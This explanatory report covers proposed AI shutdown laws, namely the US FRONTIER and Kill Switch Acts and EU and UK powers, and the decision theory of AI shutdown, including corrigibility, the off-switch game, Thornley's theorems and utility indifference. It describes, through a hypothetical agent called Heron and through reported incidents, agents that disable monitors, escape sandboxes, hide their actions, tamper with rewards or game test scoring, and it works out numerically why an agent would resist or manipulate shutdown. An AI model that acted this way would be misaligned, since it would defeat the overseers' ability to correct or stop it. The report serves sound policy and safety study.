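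The FRONTIER Act handles restarts better. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any correction that could remove the danger. The secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions are met, and answer a developer's application within 14 days. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any model later trained largely on its outputs. However, Section 8 does not require a developer to have a working off-switch before the emergency.

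Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order against Heron on 1 March. If the developer asks for a hearing the same day, the secretary must decide by 31 March, and the order lapses by 7 April unless a final order replaces it. If the developer doesn't ask for a hearing, the provisional order can last until 15 April. A final order issued that day could run until 14 July before the secretary had to make a new finding.

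Before a final order, courts can consider only constitutional challenges. Fable was offline for less than 19 days, and a provisional order of the same length could end without any judge examining the reasons for it.

The fines would deter small companies more than large ones. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay $20 million a day in fines and keep operating. Its executives would be less willing to risk the prison sentence in the FRONTIER Act.

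### An escape that harms nobody

Now suppose Heron has not been released, and staff use it to write code. One of its agents disables the monitor, leaves its sandbox and runs on a server outside the company for two days before engineers find it and stop it. The agent has caused no injuries or damage.

Heron's escape looks like a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act. The definition includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for instance by subverting a monitor. An incident can be covered even if it causes no harm. The developer would have 15 days after learning of the escape to report it, and Homeland Security could then order the developer to stop Heron.

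But the bill must also cover the company, and its wording on this is unclear. A covered company operates the technology, makes "such technology" available to others and earns at least $500 million from it. If "such technology" means Heron itself, an unreleased model can never qualify. If it means any expensive AI system, a company that already sells older models is covered, and so is Heron, as long as the computing used to develop it would cost over $100 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the first view, describing covered systems as those offered to third parties. The second view seems at least as natural, because the bill defines covered technology by its cost alone.

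The answer also depends on whether Heron escaped during a test, because covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming when Heron left its sandbox. The company's lawyer would answer that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The company's reading would also exclude the Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill, because Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

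The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for its emergency orders, and it plainly covers internal use. Evading a developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but the secretary must also find a foreseeable and material risk that the evasion will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The escape alone wouldn't be enough, so Commerce would need evidence of what Heron could have done next, such as a test showing that it could break into power stations. The developer could reply that engineers had already stopped the agent and fixed the flaw it had used.

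The bill is also unclear about how close the danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists today even if the catastrophe is years away, so "imminent" adds very little. A judge might well assume that Congress meant the word to set a stricter limit.

If Heron escaped during ordinary coding work at a company that already sells large models, Homeland Security could probably order a stop. If it escaped during a cyber test, Commerce would have the stronger claim to authority, but only if it had good evidence of Heron's abilities. An escape early in training might fall outside both bills. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a partly trained Heron might not have reached that threshold.

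The two bills could also conflict if both passed unchanged. The FRONTIER Act makes Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it, so a company that received a Homeland Security order could argue that the order was unenforceable. An order based only on a past incident might still survive. Adding one sentence would fix the conflict.

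### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills expire, and told Bloomberg Government that this "can be done in a lame duck session". If the bill doesn't pass by then, Lieu will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him their chair and will control the chamber.

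The FRONTIER Act went to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before Energy and Commerce. Its sponsors disagree with Lieu mainly about state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws that protect people more, but the new bill text had not appeared by the end of November.

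The Senate was further behind. In September John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democrat. Trump also still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

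### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce an existing law, the EU's AI Act, against companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models), or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty.

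The Commission must evaluate a model and find a serious and substantiated concern before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 sets no separate test for withdrawal, beyond a general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, may first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure is adopted, except in urgent cases. They can challenge a measure in the EU's courts, but it stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

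This procedure works better for a faulty product than for an agent in the middle of an attack. It also would do little about the escaped Heron. The Act generally excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as purely internal use that isn't essential to a service and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission could probably act only if Heron was already helping to run something the company sold. Even then, a withdrawal would take Heron off the European market but leave it running in the United States.

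A blunter British proposal in 2026 would give officials a last-resort power to shut down data centres. They could use it without the developer's cooperation and without knowing which model is causing the trouble. But they would also stop everyone else's work in the building, and they could not shut down copies of Heron abroad. The power makes little sense if a model has a faulty safeguard, but more if the developer has lost control of its own machines.

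### Why companies might need an outside switch

The main argument for these powers is that companies judge their own products, as OpenAI did with Astra. A government official reviewing Heron should not own shares in its developer.

A government can also act on every company under its jurisdiction, which no single company's gate can do. In the earlier example of three developers that each decide by majority vote, at least one released its unsafe model 51.8% of the time. If a government reviewer with a veto catches 70% of unsafe models and makes mistakes independently of the companies, the chance that any given unsafe model is released falls from 21.6% to 6.5%, and the chance that at least one is released falls to about 18%.

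Company leaders have made a similar argument. Days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Stanciuc reports that in September Amodei said the industry must slow down, and that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Their support is partly self-interested, because a rule that slows everyone would suit each of them better than slowing down alone. But it's still useful evidence that they doubt voluntary restraint will be enough.

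### Whether officials can judge a model

The 18% figure assumes that the government reviewer is good at the job. If the reviewer catches only 30% of unsafe models, at least one is still released about 39% of the time, and the reviewer may also block safe models. The Fable dispute gives some reason for worry, because the two sides could not agree on whether the flaws were serious.

The Kill Switch Act would give the decision to Homeland Security, acting through its cyber-defence agency, CISA. CISA knows about network attacks, but its expertise in judging whether a model is deceptive is less obvious. To address this, the bill would require Homeland Security to consult Commerce and the intelligence community, and to wait for an incident before acting, because an incident is easier to establish than a prediction.

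The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security and license outside verification organisations. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one of these organisations, which would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because these organisations can update their methods as the technology changes. However, they would rely on the developers for business, so their independence would depend heavily on the bill's conflict-of-interest rules.

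One clause in Section 8 could give a Commerce secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish methods for assessing a danger. If the department has published such methods, the secretary must apply them and write a technical assessment before making a formal finding. Otherwise, the secretary can skip the assessment.

Officials also need companies to be frank with them. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers who join the voluntary review may face more probing questions about their models, and suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic order affects compliance. If Heron's developer thinks a month of government testing might end in a shutdown order, it has a reason to decline the review, which it couldn't do if the review were mandatory.

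### Political misuse and slow courts

Rozenshtein places the Fable order in the context of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which the company was fighting in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove a vendetta, since researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, but the government could have sent the same unpublished letter whether it was punishing a critic or responding honestly to a threat.

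The FRONTIER Act offers the fuller protection against this. Orders need written reasons, Congress must receive a copy within three days, and Commerce must publish final orders, with redactions. An order restricting a model on these grounds by any other route would be unenforceable. The weakness is that this rule covers only restrictions made on these grounds. Lutnick's stated reason was use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that Section 8 didn't apply.

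The Kill Switch Act limits the shutdown power by requiring a real incident, proportionate orders and a report to Congress. But it defines an incident broadly, to include any case outside testing where a system conceals an action from a monitor. METR's study of agents inside four leading companies found agents trying to hide what they had done, so most large developers might eventually have an incident on record. A hostile secretary could then choose which company to shut down, and the bill sets no time limit on the order.

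Courts can correct such abuses, but usually not quickly. A company whose model earns $10 billion a year would lose about $1.2 billion during a 45-day provisional order, and neither bill provides for compensation. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company could go to the appeals court on the first day. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to wait, and the court would then have ten days to set a schedule and would be required to move as fast as possible.

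Without the wait, a company with good lawyers might persuade a judge to suspend an order within hours and keep a dangerous model running during the dispute. Both bills therefore leave an order in force during an appeal, as European law does. This seems right for the first few days but is harder to justify for six weeks, when the secretary who issued the order also decides the only appeal, even though Commerce bears the burden of proof.

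### Who gains from the rules

Large companies can survive a mistaken shutdown more easily than small ones. Google could go without one model for 45 days, but a start-up with a single product might not survive. The Kill Switch Act therefore exempts companies that earn less than $500 million from AI, but this also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has built a very dangerous model and sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act fits the danger better because it applies its emergency power to every frontier developer and reserves its heavier routine duties for the largest.

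The voluntary arrangements may favour established companies more than either bill would. Under the executive order, the government helps select the trusted partners who get a new model early, and it is likely to select companies that officials already know. A bank or software company on the list can start using Heron while its smaller rivals wait. Publishing the selection criteria would help, as would setting a date after which anyone could apply.

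### Copies and companies out of reach

All these powers work best on a model that a company runs on its own servers. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights would count as deployment, so Commerce could forbid it beforehand. After publication, an order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert" with it. It probably wouldn't cover someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the weights. In Europe, the Commission can demand a recall, but it would have the same difficulty reaching people who already have copies.

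The Kill Switch Act might work slightly better here, because it covers companies that operate AI systems as well as those that build them. If an American cloud company earned $500 million from hosting somebody else's open model, Homeland Security could order it to stop, wherever the model came from. A host that earned less would fall below the Act's revenue threshold.

The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "foreign commerce" as well as domestic ones. A Chinese developer with customers in Texas would seem to be covered by the Act. But if it has no staff or property in the United States, it has little reason to fear a fine or a prison sentence, and the Commerce Department would have to concentrate on cutting off its American customers. The developer could keep training and running the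 model at home.

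## Why a capable agent might resist or seek shutdown

Anyone with the power to stop Heron, from an engineer to a cabinet secretary, can do so only if Heron doesn't interfere. Some AI systems can't interfere. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that has no information about its off-switch and no way to reach it, so people alone determine whether it shuts down. An agent with web access and passwords might be able to disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or persuade an engineer not to shut it down. Whether such an agent stops depends partly on what it is trying to achieve.

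### Two versions of the problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent lets them alter it or turn it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are also corrigible.

They studied shutdown as a small test case. An agent has a button that is meant to stop it, and its designers must give it goals that meet five requirements:

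1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal as well as it can.

They found no design that met all five requirements. They didn't expect engineers to attach literal buttons to AI systems, but they thought that anyone who couldn't solve this simple case didn't yet understand correction in general.

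Thornley narrowed the shutdown problem to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial, since an agent that does nothing is easy to switch off. Competence also matters commercially, because some developers will build unsafe agents if no safe agent is useful.

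Under another approach, in *Human Control* (2023), an agent solves a shutdown problem if the expected result for the human is not negative. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that neither this standard nor obedience implies the other. Heron can obey and still do harm if its supervisor approves every bad plan, and it can do good work even after disabling its switch. Solving the shutdown problem would therefore not remove the need for competent people at the gate.

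### Why unfinished work is a reason to keep running

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is by the agent's own standards. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares its options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Saying that Heron "prefers" something means that its choices fit a ranking by expected utility, as a chess program's moves fit a preference for winning, and implies nothing about feelings.

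Suppose Heron's only goal is to finish a piece of work. Finishing is worth 10 and not finishing is worth 0. Heron will certainly finish unless someone presses the button, and there is a 20% chance that someone will. If Heron leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it first disables the button, and the lost time reduces the value of the finished work to 9, its expected utility is 9. So it disables the button. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Heron resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing the work, even though nobody programmed it to fear death.

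An obvious remedy is to give shutdown some value, *c*, for Heron as well. Suppose there is now a 50% chance that someone presses the button. Heron can try to change that chance in either direction, but trying reduces the value of its work by 1.

| Heron's choice | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Try to prevent a press | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
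| Try to cause a press | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

Heron prevents the press if *c* is below 7.75 and causes it if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent will take an action with drawbacks if the action makes a press less likely and the value of shutdown is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and that value is high enough.

The safe range in between shrinks as manipulation gets easier. If manipulation lowers Heron's utility by only 0.1, *c* must be between 9.775 and 10.025. A more capable agent will probably find manipulation easier, so its designers have less room for error. The range also moves with the value of Heron's work. If the work turns out to be worth 12 instead of 10, a shutdown value that was exactly right is now too low. Soares and colleagues also examined a shutdown value that adjusts automatically, which removed these incentives but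 introduced others.

Setting *c* too high is also dangerous. If Heron wants the button pressed but can't reach it, its surest method may be to do something alarming enough that people press it.

Another idea is to subtract utility whenever Heron deceives people or blocks the button. Soares and colleagues objected that Heron would then have a reason to look for forms of influence that the definition of "deceive" missed. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It's better to build an agent with no reason to look for a way around its designers.

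### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that an agent could have a reason to keep its off-switch working. In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

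Suppose Heron has a plan to rearrange a hospital's surgery schedule. The plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the hospital and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If Heron asks an administrator who never errs, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

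Real administrators make mistakes. If Heron's administrator errs with probability *e*, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. Asking therefore beats switching off only if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%, and Heron would shut itself down if *e* were higher.

Now suppose Heron has better evidence and gives the plan a 0.95 probability of being good.

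| | 60% likely to be good | 95% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 6 − 14*e* | 9.5 − 10.5*e* |
| Asking is best if *e* is below | about 0.43 | about 0.095 |

Asking an administrator who errs 20% of the time is worth 3.2 to the uncertain Heron, which is enough to make it ask. Asking the same administrator is worth 7.4 to the confident Heron, but it expects 8.5 from acting alone, so it bypasses the switch. The administrator is equally reliable in both cases, but the confident Heron has less to learn from the answer.

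If Heron's confidence is justified, the hospital gains when Heron acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch. But overconfidence is dangerous. If the plan actually has a 60% chance of being good and Heron computes 95%, Heron acts without asking, which is worth −2 to the hospital. Asking the fallible administrator would have been worth 3.2.

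They also derived a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve. In words, the incentive to ask equals

(variance of the robot's belief) × (how strongly the person's approval responds to the plan's value) − (size of the plan's expected value) × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first product is what the robot gains because a person who presses the switch usually has a reason. The second is what the robot would lose if it were switched off at random. A robot that is completely certain has a variance of zero, so it defers only if the person never errs.

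Later versions of the game had similar results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) requires the robot to also consider that the person may be irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates some preferences, and the robot estimates the rest. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is less rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, and even then uncertainty is not always enough, as the example of the Heron with 95% confidence shows.

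Designers can't solve this by making Heron as uncertain as possible, because then it couldn't tell which plans were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes the robot less valuable to its owner, and that this value falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that the robot in their game learns only from the person's decision. If Heron could learn about the hospital's needs another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

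### An agent with the wrong goal

The argument depends on the robot already wanting what the person wants. Suppose instead that Heron gets 10 for carrying out its schedule, whether or not the schedule helps the hospital. Acting without asking is then worth 10, while asking the perfect administrator is worth 6, because the administrator blocks the plan 40% of the time. Heron's uncertainty about the hospital's interests makes no difference, because its utility doesn't depend on them.

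Soares and colleagues had raised a related problem before the game existed. They imagined an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain about what produces it. The programmers assume they can correct it by telling it that they are unhappy. The agent is willing to learn, but the programmers have misdescribed what it should learn, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. When the programmers try to turn it off, it resists because shutdown would stop it from drugging people who it expects will soon be very satisfied.

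The off-switch game therefore helps most if the developer has given Heron roughly the right goal and left it suitably unsure of the details. The game leaves out the case where the developer has got the goal wrong, which is when a shutdown button is most valuable.

### Three theorems about useful agents

Thornley's theorems apply to more kinds of agent than the results of Soares and colleagues, which cover only agents that maximise expected utility. The theorems use nine conditions, most of which look harmless.

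| Condition | In plain words | Used in theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it will do at the next step and takes that into account now | 1 |
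| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself, only what follows | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects changes nothing | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equal | 2, 3 |
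| Pareto Indifference | Two histories are equally good if the agent achieves the same at every step and the button is pressed at the same time | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will give up some achievement now for enough achievement later | 3 |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Trying changes only the chance of a press. An agent that meets the first six conditions reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and reliably tries to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. It might leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

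The Second Theorem shows how rare that lack of preference would be. Suppose Heron can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If Heron is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one, because it prefers three facts to two in a long run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so Heron can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs. Real agents needn't have such tidy preferences, but an agent that distinguishes well between better and worse results will often care whether someone presses the shutdown button.

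Having to give up useful work may not deter an agent from tampering with the shutdown button. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up. Suppose Heron can find 50 facts at the first step and none at the second, or none at the first and 101 at the second. A reasonably useful agent waits for the 101. Now suppose that someone will press the button before the second step unless Heron spends the whole first step preventing it. Heron can find 50 facts and then shut down, or find none, stay on, and find 101. If Heron considers shutting down after finding 50 facts no better than staying on after finding them and finding nothing more, it gives up the 50 facts to block the button.

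A perfectly patient agent, which cares only about the total, would give up as many as 100 facts for those 101. Less patient agents would give up fewer, but they would also be worse at long projects. Perez draws this trade-off from the theorems for lawyers: the qualities that make an agent useful can also strengthen its reasons to interfere with the button. Under the Third Theorem, a patient agent will sometimes give something up to cause its own shutdown, to avoid a future it considers worse than being shut down.

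The agent's indifference to tampering looks like the easiest condition to break. A developer could put Heron in training exercises where it can block the button, and reward it for leaving the button alone. Thornley sees two problems with this. Heron may learn to avoid only the tricks that came up in training, and not recognize a decoy button or a misleading argument as tampering. Its aversion may also be strong enough to hold in training but too weak to hold when Heron finds an unusually good opportunity. Nobody understands these systems well enough to rule out either possibility. This training may still make resistance much rarer, but it can't give developers the assurance they want.

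### One reward for everything

Nayebi proved a no-go result about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, added up over time with later rewards counting for less. It shows that no such reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment with these features:

- The agent can choose to shut down, after which it receives zero reward forever.
- It can tamper with its reward, so that every later reward is a fixed amount more than twice the largest genuine one.
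- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Suppose the largest genuine reward is 1 per step, and each later step counts for 90% of the one before. The most reward Heron can get without tampering is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If tampering gives 2.1 per step, its total is 21, while shutdown gives 0. An agent that chooses perfectly will therefore tamper and abandon its ordinary goal, and it won't choose shutdown while it can get any reward by continuing. For the third feature, the proof places a large reward where the agent can reach it only through a catastrophe, and the best policy goes through the catastrophe.

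This result is less surprising than "no-go" suggests, because it follows largely from its assumptions. If an environment contains a button that more than doubles all future rewards, a perfect reward maximiser will press it. The proof also treats shutdown as the agent's choice, so it shows that the agent won't switch itself off, but not that it would stop a person from doing so. The result covers a whole class of environments, so a particular Heron with no way to tamper with its reward could avoid the problem.

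The result is still a useful warning that if a developer adds obedience to the same total as every other reward, the other rewards could outweigh it. Nayebi uses the result to argue for keeping safety rewards separate and giving them priority. Reward tampering isn't purely hypothetical, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scoring.

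### Whether a request changes the answer

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that none of this supports the common conclusion that AI might destroy humanity because nobody could switch it off. That conclusion depends on whether an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Thorstad therefore restates the problem to require that the agent shut down on request in those circumstances, not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The agent may encourage its own shutdown, which could be desirable if it is about to cause a catastrophe.

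The first objection is that although staying on helps with almost any single goal, an agent may have many, including respect for people's wishes. Most goals would also suffer in a catastrophe. For example, an agent that fetches coffee for people cannot do so if the people are gone. Showing that an agent would resist shutdown in that situation requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

Thorstad's main objection to the First Theorem is that it leaves out requests to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting off the pavement to leaving it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A shutdown request can likewise change an agent's preference by giving it new information. Suppose running is worth 10 to Heron unless it causes a disaster worth −500, and shutdown is worth 0. If Heron puts the chance of disaster at 1%, running is worth 4.9. If an urgent request raises that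 estimate to 5%, running is worth −15.5, and Heron would rather be off. An agent that cares about people's wishes might also object to ignoring a request in itself, in which case it no longer meets the condition of being indifferent to tampering.

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. They take any set of learned goals that favours shutdown and swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new goals favour staying on. If training is equally likely to produce each of these sets of goals, and there are many states to swap with, most possible agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.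 This seems right about current models, which generalise far too well for all those goals to be equally likely.

If the objections hold, anyone who cites the shutdown problem as evidence of existential risk has to defend several further assumptions about what AI agents will believe and care about. Funders and governments might give less priority to reducing that risk. Developers might also be giving up too much performance for safety (the "safety tax") by using designs that stop an agent from caring how long it runs. Thorstad adds that experiments so far are too few, and their stakes too low, to support the further assumptions.

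Thorstad's paper does not seem to have drawn a published reply yet, but the earlier work contains some answers. The objection about requests doesn't contradict the First Theorem, because a request that changes Heron's estimate can move Heron from the case where it prefers to stay on to the case where it prefers to be off. How far the estimate moves depends on how much Heron trusts the person, as in the off-switch game. If Heron thinks the person is probably confused and raises its estimate only from 1% to 1.5%, running is still worth 2.35, and Heron still has a reason to prevent the press. So this Heron stops when it agrees with the order, but the people who gave the order presumably wanted it to stop even if it disagreed.

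An agent might also act before anyone asks it to shut down. One of Thorstad's own requirements is that the agent not prevent shutdown requests, which it would have to do before a request was made. When Heron decided whether to cut off a monitoring channel, it would then have no warning to learn from. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent could be willing to give up a lot to cut the channel off. Thorstad can answer that an agent that cares about people would want to hear their warnings, and the off-switch game supports this. But this answer again assumes that the developer got the goal right.

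Thorstad considers only existential catastrophe, which suits the paper's purpose but makes the objections less relevant to a company that needs to be able to shut down its agents. The Hugging Face breach did not threaten anyone's survival, but OpenAI still needed its agents to stop. An agent that would certainly stop before causing an existential catastrophe could still resist an engineer who interrupts an ordinary task.

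### From idealised agents to trained models

The theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, but whether Heron does is an empirical question. Language models often don't behave like the agents in the proofs. A model may choose differently when someone rewords the question or adds a third option, which violates Option Set Independence. Training a model with reward also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward. It may instead have learned something closer to a set of habits, including doing what people ask.

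Thornley argues that developers can be sure an agent won't tamper with the button only if they are sure it violates at least one condition. But violating a condition doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe. One with inconsistent preferences could leave the button alone one day and block it the next. Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that would keep it shutdownable. Giving up Completeness was one possibility, but it still needed work.

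Commercial pressure may also push models towards the conditions of the Second and Third Theorems, because customers will pay more for an agent that can tell a good result from a mediocre one and keep working on a project for a week. OpenAI's long-running model put sustained effort into removing an obstacle to its task when it escaped its sandbox, though it wasn't resisting shutdown, since nobody had ordered one.

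The theory can't predict how often a trained model will resist shutdown, but it suggests four factors for experimenters to vary: how much work the model has left, how sure it is that the work is worthwhile, how far it trusts the person giving the order, and whether it can act before the order arrives. If none of these affected a model's behaviour, the theorems would probably be a poor guide to that model.

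## Designs meant to make an agent accept shutdown

The theorems about shutdown all depend on conditions, so a designer can look for an agent that violates one of the conditions without becoming useless or dangerous. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, list seven kinds of attempt. One is to keep the agent from realising that shutdown is possible. Another is to give it the goal of shutting itself down but require it to do useful work first.

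Five designs have enough theory or testing behind them to judge: utility indifference, safe interruptibility, same-length preferences, ranked safety rewards and the corrigibility transformation.

### Utility indifference

A fixed value for shutdown fails because the right value changes with Heron's prospects. In 2010 the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed compensation that changes with them. If someone presses the button, Heron receives whatever it would have expected to get without the press:

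utility after a press = expected utility of the work if nobody presses

Suppose Heron's work is worth 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it tries to prevent or cause a press, and Heron gets that value whether or not anyone presses the button. Heron therefore leaves the button alone, and it shuts down when told to because it then has nothing left to gain by running.

The mathematics depends on Heron maximising expected utility and on the compensation exactly matching Heron's own estimates. Under these assumptions, Heron plans as if nobody will ever press the button. This does little harm in ordinary work, but it gives Heron no reason to prepare for a shutdown, for instance by leaving notes for the nurses who would take over.

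It also gives Heron no reason to keep the button working. Heron would cut power to the circuit that carries the shutdown signal if doing so saved 0.1, because its work would then be worth 10.1. Soares and colleagues saw this problem and also that the agent might build other agents that ignored the button.

Heron might also take bad risks if it can influence when the button is pressed. Suppose a safe plan is worth 6, while a risky one is worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Heron should choose the safe plan, since the risky one is worth only 5 on average. But suppose it can set an alarm that makes an engineer press the button if the risky plan fails. The plan then succeeds whenever nobody presses the button, so the compensation for a press is 10. Heron now expects 10 from the risky plan whether or not the button is pressed, so it chooses that plan.

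The amount of compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that gives the agent the value it expects once it has reached a state where someone can press the button. Suppose Heron expects 8 after sending its plan to a supervisor and 9 if it avoids the supervisor. Compensation of 8 makes Heron indifferent to a press after it has sent the plan, but it still does better by never sending it. Compensation of 9, the value Heron expects from avoiding shutdown, would remove that motive.

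Researchers have mostly studied utility indifference theoretically. Thornley and colleagues say that many proposals of this kind are hard to turn into a training method or to test on simple agents.

### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied how interruptions affect learning in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). If engineers often stop an agent in one place, it may learn to avoid that place. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the agent eventually learns the behaviour that would have been best without any interruptions.

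Suppose Heron controls a delivery robot. Supplying the near ward is worth 5 and the far ward 8, but engineers stop the robot in the corridor on half of its trips to the far ward, which makes those trips worth 0. Two standard learning methods value the corridor differently:

- SARSA uses the value of the action the robot actually took next. It averages 8 and 0 to get 4, so Heron learns to prefer the near ward.
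- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next. That is still 8, so Heron keeps sending the robot to the far ward and accepts the stops.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes SARSA safely interruptible too. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so engineers can't interrupt it every time from the start. Interruptions may slow learning, but they don't make what the agent finally learns any worse.

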